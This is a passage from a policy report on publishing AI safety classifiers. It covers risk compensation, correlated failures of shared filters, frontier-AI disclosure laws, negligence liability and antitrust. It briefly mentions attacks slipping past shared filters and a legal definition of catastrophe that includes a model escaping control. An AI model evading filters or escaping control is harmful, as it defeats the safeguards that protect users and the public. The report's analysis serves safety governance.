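The closest case to a safety release in Gan's model is one where safety research becomes 25% more productive. If the laboratories did not speed up in response, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, they increase the share of computing power they devote to capability from 50% to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%. Across several such cases, racing faster cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk.

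Robert Trager, who favoured OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-safeguard, had earlier examined with Bova and colleagues whether advances in AI safety always lead to safer systems (*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, 2022). In their model, a company can make its system more capable by accepting more risk. A safety advance lowers the risk at every level of performance, but it also lets the company take on a riskier project without increasing the overall danger. Economists call this risk compensation. Some drivers, for example, may go faster when they feel protected by a seat belt.

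Suppose a company has a 4% yearly chance of a serious accident, and a free safeguard cuts it to 2%. The company then launches an agent it had considered too dangerous, one that can spend customers' money, and the risk returns to 4%. Customers get a more useful product, but the public is no safer.

According to Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, competition can completely erase the benefit of a safety advance when companies operate well below their "performance boundary", the point at which further gains in performance become too expensive. A company below that point has been limiting performance for safety's sake, so it can respond to the advance by limiting performance less. A company already at the boundary can't raise performance much further, so the advance reduces risk.

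This means a free safeguard may, surprisingly, help most when rivals are reckless, because they have already pushed performance as far as they can. When rivals are more careful, small safety advances may achieve nothing, and only a large one is sure to improve safety. A safety advance can even raise total risk in the model, but only under restrictive assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers very unlikely to hold in practice.

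The effect also depends on the type of safeguard. Modeling Cooperation notes that a safety advance reduces risk if it doesn't scale with performance. A filter for hateful messages is probably an example, because it does little to make a much more powerful model safe. Risk compensation is more likely with a better method for controlling autonomous agents, because it could let a company deploy agents it would otherwise have kept in the laboratory.

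A free safeguard can also release computing power for other uses. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study what happens when computing power becomes cheaper, which is a related but separate change. They measure safety as the odds against a disaster:

s = A × X^α / p^θ

*X* is the computing power spent on safety, and *p* is the system's performance, which grows with the computing power spent on it, raised to the exponent *β*. *A* and *α* describe how productive safety spending is, and *θ* describes how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves. Cheaper computing lowers safety if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*.

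Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, so the limit is 1, and *θ* is 2. If a company buys four times as much computing power and divides it as before, its odds of avoiding a disaster halve. Odds of 24 to 1, a 4% risk, would fall to 12 to 1, a risk of nearly 8%. If *θ* were 0.5, the extra computing power would improve those odds. The paper does not test a free safety tool, which would make safety itself easier to produce, so its result applies only to the money or computing power the tool saves.

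In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simulated race chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid more. They often chose unsafe development even when the risk to themselves could reach 90%, and those who were behind chose it more than those who were ahead. A game with volunteers can't show how a company with lawyers and a board would behave, but it suggests that struggling competitors, who can use a public release like anyone else, may be the first to trade its safety gain for speed.

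Risk compensation lowers the value of making rivals safer. If rivals offset 26% to 34% of the improvement by taking more risks, as in Gan's model, the market leader's extra $5 million gain would fall to between $3.3 million and $3.7 million. The leader should still publish, because its total gain would be at least $10.3 million against a cost of $7.5 million. If rivals offset the whole improvement, the leader's gain would fall back to $7 million, which is less than the cost.

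### One firm's definition of safe

When many companies use the same safeguard, they may also adopt its maker's judgement about what is safe. John Thickstun, a Cornell computer scientist, argued in Nolan's article that any safety standard reflects its maker's values and the weaknesses of its models. He warned that OpenAI's standards could institutionalise one view of safety, and that if the whole industry adopted one company's standards, it might stop investigating what different sectors need. A hospital's chatbot, for example, has to discuss drug doses, which a chatbot in a children's game should probably avoid.

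Shared tools can also spread errors. Bostrom warned that AI systems built from the same template might share the same flaw, and that openness makes such copying more likely. Suppose five companies each run a filter that misses 10% of attacks. If the filters fail independently, an attack that gets past one has a 10% chance of getting past each of the others. If all five companies use the same filter in the same way, an attack that works against one works against them all.

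Whether a shared filter is worse than independent ones depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one chatbot to answer. With five independent filters, the chance that at least one misses a given request is 41%, compared with 10% for the shared filter. Someone who wants to steal data from as many companies as possible would prefer the shared filter. A free classifier may also be better than what a small company had before. If so, sharing it reduces the average number of failures but makes them more likely to happen together.

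The main reply to the worry about definitions is that gpt-oss-safeguard has no built-in rulebook. Nolan gives the example of a company that wants to stop its customer service chatbot from being rude or revealing internal refund rules. OpenAI doesn't need a view on either, because the company writes the policy. This is an advantage over a classifier such as Llama Guard 4, whose categories Meta fixed in advance.

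Operators who write their own policies don't escape all of OpenAI's influence, because its model still interprets the wording. If a forum bans "harassment" without defining it, the model will rely on what it learned in training. Precise definitions and borderline examples reduce this problem, but a small company may copy OpenAI's sample policies instead. A custom policy also can't fix a weakness in the model, such as poor performance in a language that was rare in its training data. Operators can look for both kinds of error by testing the classifier on their own labelled messages, and can compare the results with those of another developer's classifier.

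## How disclosure law, liability and antitrust change the choice

Three American states and the European Union require large AI developers to disclose how they manage the worst risks, so a developer can't gain a competitive advantage by keeping that information secret. Negligence law may also push rivals to adopt a good safeguard once it is free. Antitrust law treats a firm that publishes alone very differently from rivals that make an agreement.

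### What developers have to disclose

California's SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they look for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risk, use outside assessors, and respond to serious incidents.

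When one of these large developers deploys a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. California's Office of Emergency Services receives more than the public does, including regular summaries of the risks from models the developer uses internally. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 impose most of the same duties, with some differences:

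| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

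Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard because developers offer the same models across the country. That standard may not last, since President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to the firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

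The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. Developers can show compliance by following its voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Those that sign the safety chapter give the EU's AI Office a full safety framework and a report on each model. They publish only summaries, and only when needed to assess or reduce a serious risk.

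### What they can still keep secret

Neither these laws nor the EU code requires a developer to publish source code, classifier weights, training data or the detailed policies that its classifiers apply. The state laws mention model weights mainly to require that a company's framework explain how it protects unreleased weights from theft. European regulators can demand access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it, but they must protect the developer's trade secrets.

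The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the state's regulator consider additional publication requirements if they would improve safety and transparency, but the examples it gives are incident information, plans and protocols, not software.

The state laws also cover a narrow set of harms. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime largely unsupervised, or escapes control. A developer's rules on spam, hateful messages or teenage users therefore fall outside the framework.

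Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. For example, a company might disclose that it screens biology questions with two classifiers but redact the score at which the second one blocks an answer. A competitor would learn the general design but would still have to build and tune its own system.

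The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to show the unredacted documents to an auditor. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid copying or note-taking. The public and the state then receive a redacted version of the audit report. An auditor can therefore check a secret safeguard without revealing it to the developer's rivals.

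In the earlier formula, the loss from publishing anything the law requires in a framework is zero, because secrecy is no longer an option and *S* equals *P*. The loss was probably small before these laws too. California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, which suggests that they did not consider them valuable secrets. The laws may also take away a small advantage from the most open firms, because publishing a framework no longer sets them apart.

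A developer that voluntarily publishes the classifier's weights permanently gives up trade-secret protection for them.

### When a free safeguard becomes the legal standard

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and someone is harmed as a result. Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* traces AI companies' responsibility to protect their users to centuries-old principles of English common law. The state disclosure laws still allow an injured person to sue for negligence, although New York and Illinois do not let private citizens sue over a breach of the disclosure law itself.

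A cheap new precaution can change what counts as reasonable care. The leading American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank the barges off New Jersey. Suitable radio receivers were cheap and reasonably reliable, but the tugs had no working ones, so their masters missed weather reports that should have sent them to shelter. The owner argued in effect that other tug companies did not supply radios either. Judge Learned Hand rejected this defence, writing that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device.

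The court in this case departed from industry practice slightly less than it seems. The trial judge had found that almost all coastal tugs had radios, because many masters brought their own. Hand looked instead at what the owners supplied, and found that only one company equipped its fleet.

In another case about a barge, in 1947, Hand expressed the idea as a formula. Applied to a precaution that reduces a risk without removing it, a firm is careless if it omits the precaution when

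cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Suppose a health company's chatbot has a 2% chance each year of giving advice that causes $10 million in harm, and a good filter would halve that chance. The filter is then worth 0.01 × $10 million, or $100,000 a year. If building and maintaining its own filter would cost $1 million a year, the company can reasonably go without one. If another developer releases an equally good filter that costs $60,000 a year to run, the company will find it hard to defend going without.

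A release could therefore raise the standard for every company with a similar product, including those that never download the tool. Rivals that had saved money by skipping safeguards would have to start paying for them. This would help a releasing firm that already pays for its own, although it could no longer expect customers to pay extra for a filter that every company must have. The firm would also have to meet the standard. If it advertised a classifier as effective but left it out of one of its own products, a claimant would surely point out the omission.

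To make this argument, a claimant first has to show that the tool works. Gpt-oss-safeguard did poorly when given a long policy all at once, so a company might reasonably decide not to use it that way. The tool must also fit the product. Shieldstral's weak results in Indonesian would make it a poor standard for a chatbot in Jakarta. A developer that has an equally good filter of its own has no duty to use someone else's.

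The claimant must also prove that the safeguard would have prevented the harm. Published weights make this easier, because an expert can run the harmful conversation through the classifier and see whether it flags it. The two sides could still argue about which policy and threshold the company should have used. No court has yet settled how *The T.J. Hooper* applies to AI safeguards, so the threat of liability is a plausible but uncertain reason for rivals to adopt a free tool.

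### Whether the releasing firm is liable

A firm that gives away a safeguard could be sued if the tool fails. Suppose a school downloads a free classifier released under the Apache 2.0 licence, the classifier misses a dangerous answer, and a student is hurt. The licence provides the software "as is", without a warranty, and excludes most liability for damage as far as the law permits. This gives the firm strong protection against a claim by the school, which accepted the licence, but the student never accepted it and might argue that the firm was negligent in designing the tool or describing what it could do.

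Such a claim would be difficult to win because the school chose the classifier, wrote the policy and decided whether to add other checks. OpenAI also warned users about gpt-oss-safeguard's limits when it released the model as a research preview. A firm that promised its filter would stop all dangerous answers would be in a weaker position.

The operator may also try to shift the blame. New York's law states that it does not prevent a large developer from arguing that someone else was responsible for a catastrophe, and that could include the maker of a free filter.

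In Europe, a new product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is responsible for defects in it. A large AI company that releases a classifier partly to promote its business may not qualify for the exemption, because the release could count as commercial activity. A careful firm would include some legal risk in *C*, the cost of preparing and supporting a release.

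### Publishing alone and agreeing with rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

A developer that decides by itself to publish a classifier has not made an agreement with anyone, so Section 1 does not apply. Joint safety work is more complicated. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, considers several kinds, and the last four rows below follow that analysis:

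| Conduct | Likely treatment under Section 1 |
|---|---|
| One firm publishes a classifier for anyone to use | No agreement, so no violation |
| Rivals test each other's models or share incident reports | Probably lawful under the rule of reason |
| Rivals exchange release dates or pricing plans | Risky, even without a formal agreement |
| Rivals agree to pause development or delay a release | Considerable risk that a court finds it automatically illegal |
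| Rivals set a minimum price for safer models | Automatically illegal, even if the money would pay for safety research |

Whether a pause in training is lawful can depend on how it comes about. A company that truly decides alone to stop training a dangerous model faces little antitrust risk, and companies that stop because a law requires it face none. But if companies promise one another to stop whenever any of their models fails a test, they have agreed to limit what they supply. Felstead thinks using an independent auditor and objective tests would give them a better argument for being judged under the rule of reason, but would not remove the risk.

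A developer that publishes a safety tool on its own can still face antitrust claims, because another part of the Sherman Act covers firms that improperly gain or keep a monopoly. A company that sells guardrails might claim that a large developer is giving its classifier away to drive competitors out of business. The seller would have to show that the developer was likely to recover its losses later by charging high prices. That would be hard when the weights are permanently public and several other free classifiers exist.

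### The September 2026 lawsuit

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down and improve safety. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued in federal court in California, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent subscribers nationwide.

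The complaint's allegations are unproven, and the plaintiffs will need to show that the executives' statements amounted to an agreement. Companies can support the same idea without promising one another anything. But the case shows that a company can be sued over a proposal even if it made the proposal in public.

The suit concerns an alleged agreement about the pace of development, not the sharing of safeguards. Such an agreement would reduce what customers can get, whereas publishing a classifier adds to it. The difference would be less clear if a company offered its classifier only if rivals delayed their next models.

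Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies could begin without waiting for an exemption. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether agreements to slow or coordinate new capabilities for safety need special protection. The experts weighed whether existing law already allows competitors to cooperate on safety or companies need clearer guidance from regulators. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have more room to work together than the debate suggests.

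Some critics think an antitrust exemption would protect the leading companies from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, and the Trump administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Their suspicion is reasonable when the request covers limits on development, because rivals that have promised to slow down are less of a threat to the leader. It is much less convincing when a company gives its safeguards to everyone.

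### What public release avoids, and what it cannot replace

A firm that publishes a safeguard doesn't have to negotiate with its rivals, choose which of them to include or reveal its business plans to them. Small competitors get the same files as large ones, so they can't complain that the leaders shared a useful tool only among themselves.

Private sharing has less legal certainty. The US antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The US Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the agencies were working on new guidelines. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, has asked the agencies to include a safe harbour for work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

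The old guidelines would have done little to protect the largest developers. Under them, a collaboration was generally presumed lawful if the participants had no more than 20% of the market or, for research, if at least three independent competing efforts existed. Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together receive 86% of what businesses spend on access to models. A 1993 law offers more protection. It places joint research under the rule of reason, and participants that notify the government can limit any damages they owe to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. The law does not cover agreements that restrict the sale of a product, so it probably would not protect a joint delay.

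Some safety work still has to be private, and publishing a classifier cannot replace it. One example is companies testing unreleased models together, when they can still fix a problem before it reaches customers. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour, but only models already released to the public. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an argument that antitrust concerns may discourage companies from jointly testing unreleased ones.

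Publishing safety tools cannot replace sharing threat intelligence privately. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* says that American developers are not working together to stop foreign laboratories from copying their models, and proposes a narrow change in the law. If Anthropic found a new network of fraudulent accounts, it could privately send OpenAI the details that identify them. Publishing those details would also let the people running the accounts change their methods. Congress created an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cybersecurity threats in 2015, and Felstead supports a similar one for the risks of frontier models.
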